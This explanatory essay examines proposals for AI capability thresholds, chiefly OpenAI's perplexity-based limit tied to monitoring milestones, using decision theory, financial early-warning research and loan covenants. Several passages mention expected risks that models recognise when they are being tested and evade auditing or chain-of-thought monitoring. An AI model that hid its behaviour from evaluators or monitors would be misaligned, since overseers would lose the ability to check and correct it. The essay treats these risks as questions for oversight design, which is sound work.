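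Amodei would rather have regulators set capability thresholds than cap compute, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. OpenAI has instead proposed a measure that reflects both compute and efficiency. A METR employee, writing in a personal capacity and quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, wasn't sure perplexity was exactly the right metric but thought it was much better than compute alone, because so much of the recent acceleration seems to come from efficiency.

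### What perplexity measures

In pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. It assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss or cross-entropy loss, measures how little probability it gave to the tokens that actually came next:

log-perplexity = average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability given to the correct token.

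Suppose a model gives the correct tokens in a three-token passage probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, and their average, the log-perplexity, is 0.77. Perplexity is *e* raised to that power, or about 2.15. The model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.15 equally likely tokens at each step. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a log-perplexity of 0.

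OpenAI published its scores on 22 November 2026, in a post by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The table assumes the scores use natural logarithms, as is usual in machine learning.

| Log-perplexity | Equivalent number of choices | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 2.69 | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 2.48 | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Below 2.23 | "Transformative" capabilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
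| 0.76 | 2.14 | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | Further transformative capabilities, as yet unknown |

OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year when it upgraded to the model at about 0.76, which began solving them one after another. Pachocki thinks research on pretraining could see a similar rush of discoveries as soon as 2027. Better models would then help find ways to train even better ones, and he doubts that work on monitoring would keep up.

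### The proposed limit

Pachocki would base the first common limit on perplexity and other measurements. Developers could cross it once monitoring had reached an agreed milestone. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or other models read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. He expects current methods of auditing models to get worse in the 0.68 to 0.70 range, and models to get better at recognising when someone is testing them.

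OpenAI's chief scientist does not propose 0.70, or any other number, as the limit. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), the proposal also doesn't specify what the milestone is, how to measure it or who would verify it. It is structured like an if-then commitment, but it still lacks a threshold and a condition for ending the halt.

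On 30 November, OpenAI followed up with an essay by Sam Altman, its chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president. They want limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and say these limits could loosen as safety techniques and human abilities improve. They also want developers to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each capability threshold. They call perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ" and would use it alongside other evaluations. They think the conditions for passing the first threshold should focus on whether people can still monitor the models.

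*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the essay also doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that developers respect it, or what would happen to a developer that didn't.

Perplexity is also an odd way to compare a model's intelligence with people's. Unlike an IQ score, which compares a person with other people, log-perplexity has no useful human reference point. *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (Shlegeris et al., 2022) found that even fairly small models of the time beat people at predicting the next token, the task perplexity measures. By that measure, AI surpassed humans years before it could do most of their jobs.

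### Can anyone compare or check the scores?

Pachocki lists four weaknesses of his metric, the first being that it is hard to compare across developers. Developers train on different mixtures of data and test on different text. They also divide text into tokens differently, which changes the average per token even if two models predict the text equally well. Suppose the negative logarithms for a passage add up to 700. The log-perplexity is 0.70 if one developer's system splits the passage into 1,000 tokens, but 0.78 if another's splits it into 900 longer ones. A developer that wanted to avoid reaching a limit of 0.70 could do so partly by choosing longer tokens.

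Mustafa Suleyman, who leads AI at Microsoft, suggests measuring the error per byte of text instead, which would remove this problem. Developers would still need to agree on which text to use.

OpenAI calculates its scores on a fixed snapshot of its own code, which it kept out of the training data, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Pachocki chose this dataset because OpenAI relies on it most. But the code is private, so third parties can't verify the figures, as Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports. Microsoft ran its own MAI-2 Base model on the same code, with OpenAI's permission, and got 0.819, close to the score of the model underlying GPT-5.6 Sol. This shows that two companies can compare models if one lets the other use its data, but it doesn't confirm the scores of OpenAI's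 models.

A public dataset would let anyone repeat the measurement, but its text could end up in training data and make later models look better than they are. An independent body could keep a secret dataset and run each developer's model on it, although developers would have to give that body access to models they haven't released.

OpenAI's own trend is also open to doubt. Mowshowitz reports a concern that the scores may not correct for a change in how OpenAI divided text into tokens after GPT-4. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI progress, worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, since OpenAI admits that the test data is limited.

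### What a better score leaves out

The second weakness Pachocki lists is that perplexity doesn't correspond directly to any task people care about. According to PYMNTS, Google DeepMind researchers have objected that a low perplexity score doesn't prove accuracy. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that the more accurate model doesn't always get the better score. A new model that is more confident than the old one gets the better score only if its accuracy rises enough to match.

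For example, two models might each answer ten questions that have two possible answers. The first always gives its chosen answer a probability of 0.8 and gets eight right, so its log-perplexity is 0.50. The second always gives its chosen answer a probability of 0.999 and gets nine right. Its log-perplexity is 0.69, which is worse, even though it made half as many mistakes.

For a safety trigger, averaging across domains is probably a bigger problem. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, warns that the overall figure can look reasonable while a few domains have very high losses. The overall figure can also barely change when a model improves greatly in one domain. If virology made up one-thousandth of the test text, and a model's loss on it fell from 1.0 to 0.5, that drop would lower the overall loss by only 0.0005. Test text taken from a company's codebase may contain no virology.

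Pachocki also concedes that perplexity misses advances outside pretraining. Mowshowitz points out that in OpenAI's own data, the perplexity score barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Most of OpenAI's progress in those years came from later stages of training and from the shift to models that reason step by step, so a perplexity trigger would have missed nearly all of it.

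A perplexity limit might push developers towards progress it can't detect. A company that had to stop at 0.70 could stop pretraining at 0.71 and put the rest of its budget into reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to solve science problems and write code. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in response to OpenAI's. He considers loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he thinks a complete system for pacing development would have to make up for its drawbacks as a limit.

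The fourth weakness is that nobody knows how low the score can go. Text is partly unpredictable, so even a perfect model would have some loss. If the floor is 0.60, going from 0.76 to 0.68 removes half of the avoidable error. If the floor is 0.40, the same improvement removes only about a fifth. Pachocki expects smaller gains in perplexity to correspond to larger leaps in intelligence as models approach the floor. If he is right, developers who spaced their limits evenly would allow a larger leap in intelligence at each step.

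### Drawing a line before an unknown capability

Pachocki emphasises that it was not at all clear beforehand which capabilities would appear at which score. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, says that nobody predicted this. Pachocki also doesn't know what will appear between 0.68 and 0.70, and he thinks developers may not be testing for it today.

The case for that range extrapolates from earlier surprises. The score improved by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the range begins 0.06 to 0.08 below the level where the mathematical results appeared. If improvements of this size brought surprising capabilities before, it is reasonable to expect more. But the same reasoning would support a threshold at 0.72 almost as well. It also relies on a few models from one company, whose scores were matched with their capabilities after the fact. Mowshowitz accepts that scores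 and capabilities improved together, but asks how much of this is just because everything about the models was improving over time.

An arbitrary threshold can still be useful if crossing it has modest consequences. For example, the EU can defend its threshold of 10^25 operations because crossing it mainly prompts closer examination, and the provider can contest the result. A perplexity threshold that required developers to notify one another and run agreed tests would be similarly easy to defend. Pachocki wants something like this, with shared norms for evaluating the new models in place by the time developers first use them. Persuading a company to halt at 0.70 would be much harder, because nobody can say what is dangerous about 0.69.

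The better argument for a halt is that models become harder to monitor as they become more capable, whatever the new capabilities are. Developers could test this by having models misbehave in known ways and counting how often the monitors catch them. They could then set a minimum catch rate and use perplexity forecasts to judge whether the next model is likely to fall below it. Neither Pachocki's post nor the essay by Altman and Brockman gives catch rates at different scores. Without them, the 0.68 to 0.70 range is a good reason to have better monitors ready in time, but it does little to justify stopping at any particular number.

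## How early should a trigger fire?

A trigger that fires early leaves more time to respond, but it also fires more often when nothing is wrong. The best threshold depends on how common the danger is, how accurate the test is, and how much harm a false alarm or a missed danger would do. Signal detection theory combines these factors in one rule.

### When is an alarm worth acting on?

Let C be the cost of a false alarm. For an AI developer, that might be the revenue and useful research lost to an unnecessary delay. Let M be the net loss that acting on a true alarm avoids, which is the harm prevented minus the cost of preventing it. If the probability of danger after an alarm is *p*, acting saves *p* × M on average and wastes (1 − *p*) × C. The developer should act if the saving is larger than the waste, which is the case when

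*p* > C / (C + M).

If M equals C, danger has to be more likely than not. If M is nine times C, a 10 percent chance is enough.

Suppose 5 percent of new models have some dangerous capability, and a test flags 90 percent of the dangerous models and 20 percent of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 models, the test would flag 45 of the 50 dangerous ones and 190 of the 950 harmless ones. A flagged model would therefore have only a 19 percent chance of being dangerous (45 of 235), and an unflagged model would have a 0.65 percent chance (5 of 765).

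If M is 100 times C, the bar is about 1 percent, and the developer should act on the alarm even though four alarms in five are false. If M is only 3 times C, the bar is 25 percent, and the developer should ignore the alarm. The test can change the decision only if M is between about 4 and 152 times C. The developer shouldn't act even on an alarm if M is below that range. If M is above it, even a 0.65 percent chance is too high, and the developer should put the safeguards in place regardless of the test result.

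The base rate, or how common dangerous models are, matters as much as the quality of the test. If only 1 new model in 1,000 were dangerous, a model that set off the alarm on the same test would have a 0.45 percent chance of being dangerous. The developer should then ignore the alarm even if M were 100 times C.

A developer would probably set a higher bar than the public would, because it loses the revenue if it delays a release, while other people would suffer most of the harm from a catastrophe. Suppose M is 30 times C for society as a whole, which puts the bar at about 3 percent. A developer that bore all of C but only a tenth of M would set its bar at 25 percent, and so would ignore some alarms that the public would want it to act on. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for independent audits of AI developers, notes that people also disagree about the thresholds that decide who gets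 audited, with some more willing to accept needless audits and others more willing to let some dangerous systems escape close scrutiny.

### Testing more than once

Developers run many tests on each model, and every test adds another chance of a false alarm. If a developer runs six independent tests, each with a false-positive rate of 20 percent, a harmless model has a 74 percent chance of setting off at least one (1 − 0.8^6). To keep the overall rate at 20 percent, the developer would have to lower each test's false-positive rate to about 3.7 percent.

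Real tests aren't fully independent, since a harmless model with an unusual style of answering might set off several of them for the same reason. That keeps the total below 74 percent and means that six alarms may provide little more evidence than one.

A two-stage trigger reduces false alarms because the developer acts only if a second test confirms the first. Suppose the first test catches 95 percent of dangerous models but also flags 40 percent of harmless ones, and the second catches 90 percent of dangerous models and flags 10 percent of harmless ones. Suppose also that within each group, dangerous or harmless, the result of one test doesn't help predict the result of the other. The table compares this trigger with the single test and with acting on any alarm out of six, again for 1,000 models of which 50 are dangerous.

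| Trigger | Dangerous models caught | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 45 | 190 | 19% |
| Any alarm in six tests | 50 | 701 | 7% |
| Two stages, both must go off | 43 | 38 | 53% |

Compared with the single test, the two-stage trigger avoids 152 false alarms per 1,000 models, but it raises the share of dangerous models missed from 10 percent to 14.5 percent, or 2.25 more misses per 1,000 models. The second stage is therefore worthwhile only if M is below about 68 times C (152 divided by 2.25). If M is 100 times C, the second stage does more harm than good, because a model that set off the first test but not the second would still have a 1.4 percent chance of being dangerous, which is above the 1 percent threshold.

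The two-stage trigger is also less useful if both tests make the same mistakes. If every harmless model that set off the second test had also set off the first, the false-alarm rate would be 10 percent instead of 4 percent, and a model that set off the alarm would have about a 31 percent chance of being dangerous.

So far the decision rule has covered only one possible response. In practice the developer can take a less disruptive step after the first alarm, such as starting work on safeguards, and halt only after the second. The first step has a smaller C, so it needs less evidence. Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues (2022), in *Predictable Financial Crises*, suggest the same approach for financial regulators, who might take mild precautions on a loose warning sign and stronger ones on a strict sign. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), which concerns a government-led project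 to build very powerful AI, recommends a significant buffer between the capabilities that staff must report and those that would pause development. It also recommends that the project set its reporting thresholds very conservatively while it works out better ones. This fits the decision rule because C is much smaller for reporting than for pausing.

### Lead time

An accurate trigger is of little use if it fires too late. M includes only the harm that the response can prevent, so it shrinks towards zero if the danger arrives before the safeguards are ready.

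Suppose a developer tracks an indicator that doubles every 4 months, such as the length of task a model can complete. It tests every 3 months and needs 6 months to build safeguards. In the worst case, the indicator passes the trigger just after a test. The developer finds out 3 months later and finishes the safeguards 6 months after that. In those 9 months the indicator doubles 2.25 times, growing by a factor of about 4.8 (2^2.25). The trigger must therefore be set at about 21 percent of the dangerous level.

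In general, if tests come every *t* months, safeguards take *s* months and the indicator doubles every *d* months, then

trigger level = dangerous level × 2^(−(*t* + *s*) / *d*).

The required trigger level depends heavily on how fast the indicator grows. If the indicator doubled every 3 months, the trigger would have to be set at 12.5 percent of the dangerous level, and if it doubled every 2 months, at 4.4 percent. A developer that left its trigger at 21 percent could be more than 2 months late with its safeguards if the doubling time fell to 3 months, and 4.5 months late if it fell to 2 months. This is a particular problem for triggers meant to warn of automated AI research, because that automation would itself speed up growth after the developer had set the trigger.

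Testing more often helps a little. With monthly tests, the original trigger could be set at 30 percent of the dangerous level. Preparing safeguards in advance helps more. If the developer needed only 2 months to finish them, it could keep testing every 3 months and set the trigger at 42 percent. It could also schedule tests by growth in effective compute instead of by the calendar, as Anthropic's first policy did. Tests would then come more often when growth sped up, but safeguards would still take as long to build. The factor of 1.5 that Anthropic's buffer left would last only about 2 months if effective compute grew ninefold a year.

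If the true dangerous level is half what the developer thinks, it loses one doubling, and the 9 months become 5.

A model that reaches 21 percent of the dangerous level is, by assumption, not dangerous yet. An early trigger is a forecast, so its alarm can only be true or false relative to a time limit. In this example, the alarm is true if the danger would arrive within 9 months without a response. An alarm followed by a plateau would be false, even if the developer had measured the indicator perfectly.

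### What past financial crises can teach

Economists usually grade forecasts of this kind by picking an indicator, choosing the level that counts as a signal, and counting how often a crisis follows within a set time. Graciela Kaminsky and Carmen Reinhart helped establish this method in the late 1990s. They scored an indicator by its noise-to-signal ratio, which is the false-alarm rate divided by the detection rate. The ratio for the single test in the invented example is 20/90, or 0.22, while random signals would give 1.

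Alessi and Detken (2009), in *'Real Time' Early Warning Indicators for Costly Asset Price Boom/Bust Cycles*, argue that a good ratio isn't enough, because policymakers may still find the mistakes unacceptable. They tried 89 indicators on 18 rich countries, looking for warnings of booms in share and property prices that ended badly for the economy. They gave missed booms a weight θ and false alarms a weight 1 − θ:

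loss = θ × (share of pre-boom quarters without a signal) + (1 − θ) × (share of other quarters with a signal).

They then asked how much each indicator reduced this loss compared with the best policy that ignored the indicator. That policy is never to react if θ is below one half, and to assume that a costly boom is always coming if θ is above one half.

With equal weights, the best indicator was how far global private credit had risen above its trend. It gave a signal in 82 percent of the quarters in the year and a half before a costly boom, and in 32 percent of other quarters. The first signal came 5.5 quarters ahead on average. Using the indicator reduced the policymaker's loss from 50 percent to 25 percent. With θ at 0.8, which makes misses matter four times as much as false alarms, even the best indicator reduced the loss only from 20 percent to about 13 percent, and it gave false signals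 in 63 percent of the quarters with no costly boom ahead. A policymaker who is very afraid of misses gains little from a warning system, because being on guard all the time works almost as well.

Giving equal weight to the miss rate and the false-alarm rate can be misleading when the danger is rare, because the weights apply to rates and not to the number of mistakes. If 5 percent of models are dangerous, equal weights make one missed model count 19 times as much as one false alarm. Sarlin's *On policymakers' loss function and the evaluation of early warning systems* adds base rates to the calculation, so that policymakers can state their preferences about individual mistakes.

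Greenwood and colleagues studied financial crises in 42 countries between 1950 and 2016. A country enters their "red zone" when business credit and share prices, or household credit and house prices, both grow unusually fast over three years. Their "yellow zone" has lower cutoffs and includes the red zone.

| Warning sign | Crises it preceded | Share of signals that came within three years before a crisis | Average warning before the crises it caught |
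|---|---|---|---|
| Businesses and households both in the red zone | 7 of 44 | 79% | 3.0 years |
| Either in the red zone | 32 of 50 | 36% | 3.6 years |
| Either in the yellow zone | 41 of 50 | 20% | 6.3 years |

Looser triggers caught more crises and gave more warning, but a smaller share of their signals were right. Requiring both signs worked much worse here than in the invented two-stage trigger. It missed 84 percent of crises because excessive business lending and excessive household lending are largely separate problems, and either can lead to a crisis. An AI developer would make the same mistake if it required alarms from both a virology test and a chemistry test before acting, because a confirming test should look for the same danger as the first.

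Greenwood and colleagues calculate when a regulator should take a precaution that would reduce the severity of a coming crisis by 30 percent, but cost 2 percent of a year's economic output if no crisis was coming. They put the cost of a crisis at 150 percent of a year's output, so C is 2 and M is 45. They conclude that the regulator should act once the chance of a crisis within three years passes 31 percent. The simple rule gives a much lower threshold, 2/(2 + 45), or about 4 percent. The 31 percent is an average over all the alarms that the best trigger would raise, and covers three years. The 4 percent applies to the weakest alarm still worth acting on, and Greenwood and colleagues' calculation starts from the chance of a crisis in a single year. A developer that used the average as its threshold would ignore many alarms that it should act on.

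These warning systems have a mixed record. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly… signals of currency crises* describes a 2003 re-examination that found Kaminsky's approach identified vulnerable economies but raised many false alarms and couldn't predict exactly when a crisis would come. Of Alessi and Detken's two best indicators, the credit measure gave persistent warnings about the boom of 2005 to 2007, while the money-supply measure gave none.

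AI developers have a more basic problem. The catastrophes their thresholds describe haven't happened, so nobody can count how many a test would have caught. Alessi and Detken were able to do most of their calculations using only information available at the time, but they had to choose the cutoffs with hindsight, from all the costly booms between 1979 and 2002. Choosing them at the time would have required each country to have already had at least one such boom.

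Developers can estimate some of the inputs in other ways. They know roughly what a delay would cost them. They can estimate a detection rate by training a model in a harmless skill of similar difficulty and checking whether the test detects it. False-positive rates are harder to estimate, because a model that has caused no harm may still be capable of it. The base rate and M depend on who might misuse a model and how much damage those people could do, and developers can't learn either by testing the model.

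### From acceptable risk to a capability threshold

Koessler and colleagues propose starting from the harm. A regulator or developer would first set a risk threshold, the highest acceptable probability of a given amount of harm. It would then model how a capability could lead to that harm and find the level of capability at which the risk would exceed the threshold. That level, with some allowance for other considerations, would become the capability threshold.

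They observed in 2024 that developers mostly asked whether a capability could cause a catastrophe, not how likely it was to do so. Ignoring likelihood, much like ignoring a base rate, can make thresholds too strict, because attackers may lack access to the model or society may improve its defences. Risk thresholds also let a developer compare dangers in the same units, such as expected deaths, so that it notices if it is accepting far more risk from cyberattacks than from biological weapons. A developer that has stated in advance how much risk is too much will also find it harder to decide later that whatever risk its model poses is acceptable.

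They mainly doubt whether anyone can estimate the risks well enough. There have been few incidents to learn from, and the relevant knowledge is split between developers, who understand the models, and governments, who have intelligence about attackers. A developer could also exploit the uncertainty to produce a conveniently low estimate. As one remedy, they suggest having different assessors estimate different steps of an attack, so that no assessor controls the final figure.

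There is also no agreed level of acceptable risk to copy from elsewhere. Across the industries and countries that Koessler and colleagues cite, the acceptable chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year. They therefore think that risk thresholds should inform capability thresholds but not determine them. A developer whose risk estimate exceeded the risk threshold might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run more tests, before going ahead.

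Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) tried to apply this approach in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*. For each type of attack, they multiplied the number of attempts per year by the chance that an attempt succeeds and the harm from a success, then compared the totals with and without AI. For biological weapons, they found the evidence too limited to support any number. For automated AI research, they gave up on estimating harm and proposed a threshold based on a break in the trend of AI progress. They calculated a result for cyberattacks, but described its parameter values as their own illustrative assumptions.

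Even the present cost of cybercrime is very uncertain. Anterola and colleagues use an estimate of $500 billion a year, with a 90 percent confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Suppose, for illustration, that delaying a model unnecessarily would cost $500 million, and that delaying a dangerous one would avoid a net loss equal to 1 percent of that annual damage. A delay would then be justified if the probability that the model was dangerous exceeded 9 percent on the central estimate, 33 percent on the low one or 5 percent on the high one. The alarm in the first example, which implied a 19 percent probability of danger, would justify a delay on the central estimate but not on the low one. If the developer counted only the $16.6 billion in losses that people reported to the FBI in 2024, it would wait until it was 75 percent sure the model was dangerous.

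## How do loan covenants work as triggers?

AI developers have almost no record of past alarms to learn from, but banks have written triggers into loans for decades. *Renegotiation of financial contracts* (Roberts and Sufi, 2009) found financial covenants in more than 95 percent of 1,000 credit agreements between American public companies and their lenders.

Lenders need covenants because a borrower can make a loan riskier after receiving the money. Suppose a company is worth $320 million and owes $300 million. Its owners could swap the safe business for a venture with an even chance of being worth $500 million or $100 million. The venture is worth $300 million on average, $20 million less than the safe business. But the owners' average share rises from $20 million to $100 million, because they keep $200 million if the venture succeeds and lose only their $20 million if it fails. The lender's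 average share falls from $300 million to $200 million. Smith and Warner (1979), in *On financial contracting*, studied how debt contracts control such conflicts between shareholders and lenders.

A lender can't watch every decision or list every bad venture in the contract. Gârleanu and Zwiebel point out in *Design and Renegotiation of Debt Covenants* (2003) that courts probably couldn't enforce a general promise to make only worthwhile investments. So lenders use accounting figures as a proxy for the quality of a company's projects.

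### An invented loan

Suppose a company borrows $300 million and earns $100 million a year before interest. A covenant caps its debt at four times its yearly earnings. Its debt starts at three times its earnings. The company would breach the covenant if its earnings fell below $75 million, or if its total debt rose above $400 million without an increase in earnings.

With earnings of $75 million, the company can still pay its interest three times over. Earnings would have to fall another 68 percent, to $24 million, before they no longer covered the interest. If yearly earnings were shrinking by $5 million every quarter, this safety buffer would give the lender about two and a half years of lead time. A sudden collapse would give it far less, especially since companies usually report on covenants only once a quarter.

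### After a breach

A breach gives the lender the same rights as a missed payment. The lender can demand the whole $300 million at once and cancel any unused credit. *Creditor Control Rights, Corporate Governance, and Firm Value* (Nini, Smith and Sufi, 2009) reports that lenders almost always waive the breach, but use the threat to bargain over what the borrower must give in return.

Digital Generation Systems was in breach of a debt covenant at the end of September 2005. Its lenders granted a waiver in November. In return, they cut its credit line from $15 million to $4.5 million, raised its interest rate by one percentage point, halved its permitted capital spending and tightened the limits on dividends. The company had very strong cash flows the following year.

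In the hypothetical loan, an extra percentage point of interest would cost the company $3 million a year. The lender might also demand more information. Commercial lenders told Chava and Roberts (*How Does Financing Impact Investment*, 2008) that after a breach they sometimes moved a borrower from quarterly reports to monthly or even weekly ones.

Luneva (2025) distinguishes waivers, which suspend a covenant for a short time, from amendments, which change it for years. A lender that expected earnings to recover soon might waive the limit for two quarters. If it thought the limit was too strict, it could raise it to 4.5 times earnings, which would lower the trigger from $75 million to about $67 million. Lenders and borrowers also amend covenants when there has been no breach. If several banks share a loan, a majority can usually grant a waiver, but changes to the interest rate, the term or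 the collateral often need a unanimous vote.

Some responses are automatic. Roberts and Sufi found that 73 percent of the agreements they studied had a pricing grid, which changes the interest rate as, for example, debt rises relative to earnings. A typical grid adds a quarter of a percentage point each time the ratio rises by 0.5. In the invented loan, a rise in debt from three to four times earnings would add $1.5 million a year in interest before the company had breached any covenant.

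### Why does control change hands?

*An Incomplete Contracts Approach to Financial Contracting* (Aghion and Bolton, 1992) explains why it may be better for a lender to wait than to demand a say in the company's decisions from the start. The paper considers a founder with no money and a wealthy investor. The investor cares only about financial returns, while the founder also values other benefits, such as the satisfaction of running the business. If no contract can align their interests, they have to settle who controls the company and when.

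Suppose a founder and an investor can either sell a business or continue it. A sale brings the investor $90 million. Continuing brings the investor $85 million if trade is good and $50 million if it is bad, and gives the founder satisfaction worth $30 million either way. In good times, continuing is worth more in total ($115 million against $90 million), but an investor in control would sell, and the founder has no money to change the investor's mind. In bad times, selling is worth more ($90 million against $80 million), but a founder in control would continue unless the investor paid him to stop. The best contract therefore leaves the founder in control while trade is good and gives the investor control when it turns bad. Earnings can serve as the signal for that transfer. Vauhkonen (2002), in *An incomplete contracts approach to financial contracting*, showed that Aghion and Bolton's main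 result about contingent control holds only under an additional condition.

It also doesn't explain why lenders get control so early. Gârleanu and Zwiebel argue that this happens because the owners know more than the lender does. Suppose half of all owners could use a future project to shift $5 million of value from the lender to themselves, and the other half could shift $25 million. The lender can't tell them apart, so if it lets owners invest freely, it charges all of them for an average loss of $15 million. An owner who could shift only $5 million is overpaying by $10 million, and would rather give the lender a veto. The lender then has to investigate only if a worthwhile project comes up, and it can lift the veto for a fee.

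This account predicts that covenants start out tight and that lenders often relax them. In the version published in 2009, Gârleanu and Zwiebel say that the evidence matches this prediction and that renegotiation never tightens covenants. "Never" seems too strong, given what happened to Digital Generation Systems. One explanation, suggested by their earlier draft, is that the lender gives up a restriction that is getting in the borrower's way and takes others that don't yet bind. Roberts (2011) argues in *The Role of Dynamic Renegotiation and Asymmetric Information in Financial Contracting* that borrowers accept such restrictive contracts because they can renegotiate them.

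### Performance covenants and capital covenants

Lenders can also reduce the borrower's desire to gamble by limiting its debt. If the company worth $320 million owed only $100 million, its owners would have $220 million of their own at stake. The risky venture would leave them with either $400 million or nothing, an average of $200 million, so they would turn it down. The lender would get its $100 million back either way.

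Christensen and Nikolaev (2012), in *Capital Versus Performance Covenants in Debt Contracts*, use this difference to divide covenants into two types. Performance covenants depend on profitability, like the cap of four times earnings, and act as tripwires that give the lender control when the company does badly. Capital covenants depend on the balance sheet, such as a minimum net worth, and limit how much of the company is financed by debt. This keeps the owners' interests closer to the lender's at all times, but it restricts healthy companies too. Performance covenants avoid this drawback but need accounting figures that a contract can rely on.

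Christensen and Nikolaev report in a summary of their paper that lenders tend to prefer performance covenants when a company's accounts are a good guide to its credit risk. Unlike capital covenants, these covenants usually come with direct bans on certain decisions and help predict when the parties will renegotiate. The results are associations, because companies and lenders choose all the terms of a loan together.

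The parties can also improve the figures a tripwire uses. Vashishtha and Weber (2019), in *Direct Evidence on the Informational Properties of Earnings in Loan Contracts*, studied companies that disclosed the earnings figure used to check their covenants. These tailored figures predicted cash flow significantly better than earnings under standard accounting rules did.

### What happens to companies in breach?

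Companies that breach a covenant invest less, but they might have done so anyway because their business is doing badly. Chava and Roberts dealt with this by comparing companies just above and just below a covenant threshold. If a covenant requires a net worth of $1 billion, a company with $1.05 billion and one with $0.95 billion are probably much alike, except that only the second has given its lender control. A sudden drop in investment at the threshold is therefore probably due to the breach.

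Chava and Roberts studied American companies between 1994 and 2005 whose loans required either a minimum net worth or a minimum current ratio, which is short-term assets divided by short-term debts. About a third of the companies breached a covenant. In the raw figures, companies in breach invested 26 to 39 percent less than the others. After they adjusted for differences such as cash flow and investment opportunities, the fall was about 13 percent, or 1 percent of the company's capital per quarter. Using only companies within 20 percent of the threshold, they estimated a fall of between 0.7 and 1 percent of capital.

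Investment fell most where the lender had most reason for suspicion. Companies that were new to their lender cut investment by 1.7 percent of capital per quarter, compared with 0.2 percent for those with a long-standing lender. Companies with large cash reserves, which managers can more easily waste, cut it by 2.1 percent, and those with little cash by 0.2 percent. This suggests that lenders were responding to what they didn't know about the borrower, not just to its poor financial figures. Chava and Roberts caution that the fall in investment may be good or bad, since a lender can block worthwhile projects as well as wasteful ones.

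One weakness of these studies is that they inferred breaches from accounting data. Ferracuti (2024) finds that such estimates rarely miss a real breach but often report one that didn't happen. Mistakes are easiest to make near the threshold, where these studies most need accurate data. Stock market reactions and renegotiations accompany real breaches but not estimated ones.

Nini and colleagues avoided this problem by using breaches that companies reported themselves. In their published 2012 paper, they found that 10 to 20 percent of American nonfinancial companies reported being in breach in any given year between 1996 and 2008. In their 2009 working paper, they found that the chance of a company forcing out its chief executive rose from about 1.5 percent before the breach to roughly 4 percent in the quarter after it. Companies' assets grew by 10 percent in the year before the breach and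 shrank by 6 percent in the year after. Their operating cash flow then recovered, and their shares beat the expected return by about 5 percent a year.

Nini and colleagues conclude that lenders' actions raise the value of the average company in breach. The working paper tests the main objection, that companies often recover from a bad patch without help, and finds that this can't explain the improvement. *Creditor control rights and resource allocation within firms* also cites early evidence that breaches are costly to shareholders. The two findings are compatible, since share prices fell in the month a company first reported a breach and did better afterwards. The fall may partly reflect the bad news that caused the breach.

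Covenants also affect companies that never breach them, so a study of breaches alone would miss part of their effect. Adler finds that companies borrow less as they get closer to the threshold and become more likely to issue shares or use their cash instead.

Most changes to loans have nothing to do with a trigger. Among Roberts and Sufi's loan agreements with terms longer than a year, more than 90 percent had their amount, interest or maturity renegotiated before the loan was due. Fewer than 18 percent of these renegotiations were linked to a breach or a missed payment. Roberts later found that the typical bank loan is renegotiated five times, or about every nine months.

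### How far does the comparison go?

Most parts of a covenant have a counterpart in an AI developer's commitment, but the people in charge of them are different.

| Part | Bank loan | Voluntary AI commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | The borrower can't repay | A model contributes to a catastrophe |
| Proxy | Debt relative to earnings | Test scores, compute or expert judgement |
| Who writes the trigger | Borrower and lender | Developer |
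| Who measures | Borrower, under accounting rules and with outside auditors | Usually the developer, with tests it chose |
| Who has the control right | Lender | Usually the developer |
| Strongest response | The lender demands its money back | The developer halts training |
| Price of a waiver | A fee, higher interest or tighter terms | At most, having to disclose it |
| Who bears the loss from a miss | Mostly the lender and the owners | Mostly the public |

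The largest difference is that breaching a loan covenant gives control rights to the lender, which led to the changes that Chava and Roberts and Nini and colleagues measured. A developer that waives its own trigger has nobody to bargain with and gives up nothing. In the example of the founder and the investor, this is like the founder staying in control in bad times and only promising to sell. The research on covenants therefore supports triggers that transfer control, but is weak evidence about triggers that don't.

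A lender also has its own money at stake. *Financial Shocks to Lenders and the Composition of Financial Covenants* (Christensen, Macciocchi and colleagues, 2017) presents evidence that lenders use stricter control rights when they are worried about running down their capital. If a lender waives a covenant, it can charge more interest for the extra risk. Members of the public have even more at stake in an AI catastrophe, but they get nothing if a developer waives its trigger.

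Giving control to someone with money at stake wouldn't fully solve this, because lenders protect their own money. *Senior Lender Monitoring and Bankruptcy Inefficiency* finds that lenders who are first in line for repayment have less reason to monitor a company closely once its assets would cover what it owes them, even if other creditors could still lose money. An investor with $1 billion in an AI developer would similarly have a reason to protect that money, but not necessarily to prevent a much larger loss to everyone else.

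The figures a lender receives are also imperfect. "Debt" can mean different things in different loans, which is one reason Chava and Roberts chose covenants on net worth and the current ratio. But outside accountants audit a public company's annual accounts, and the lender agrees to the definitions before lending. When an AI developer changes one of its own tests, outsiders often can't tell whether the test has become more accurate or just easier to pass.

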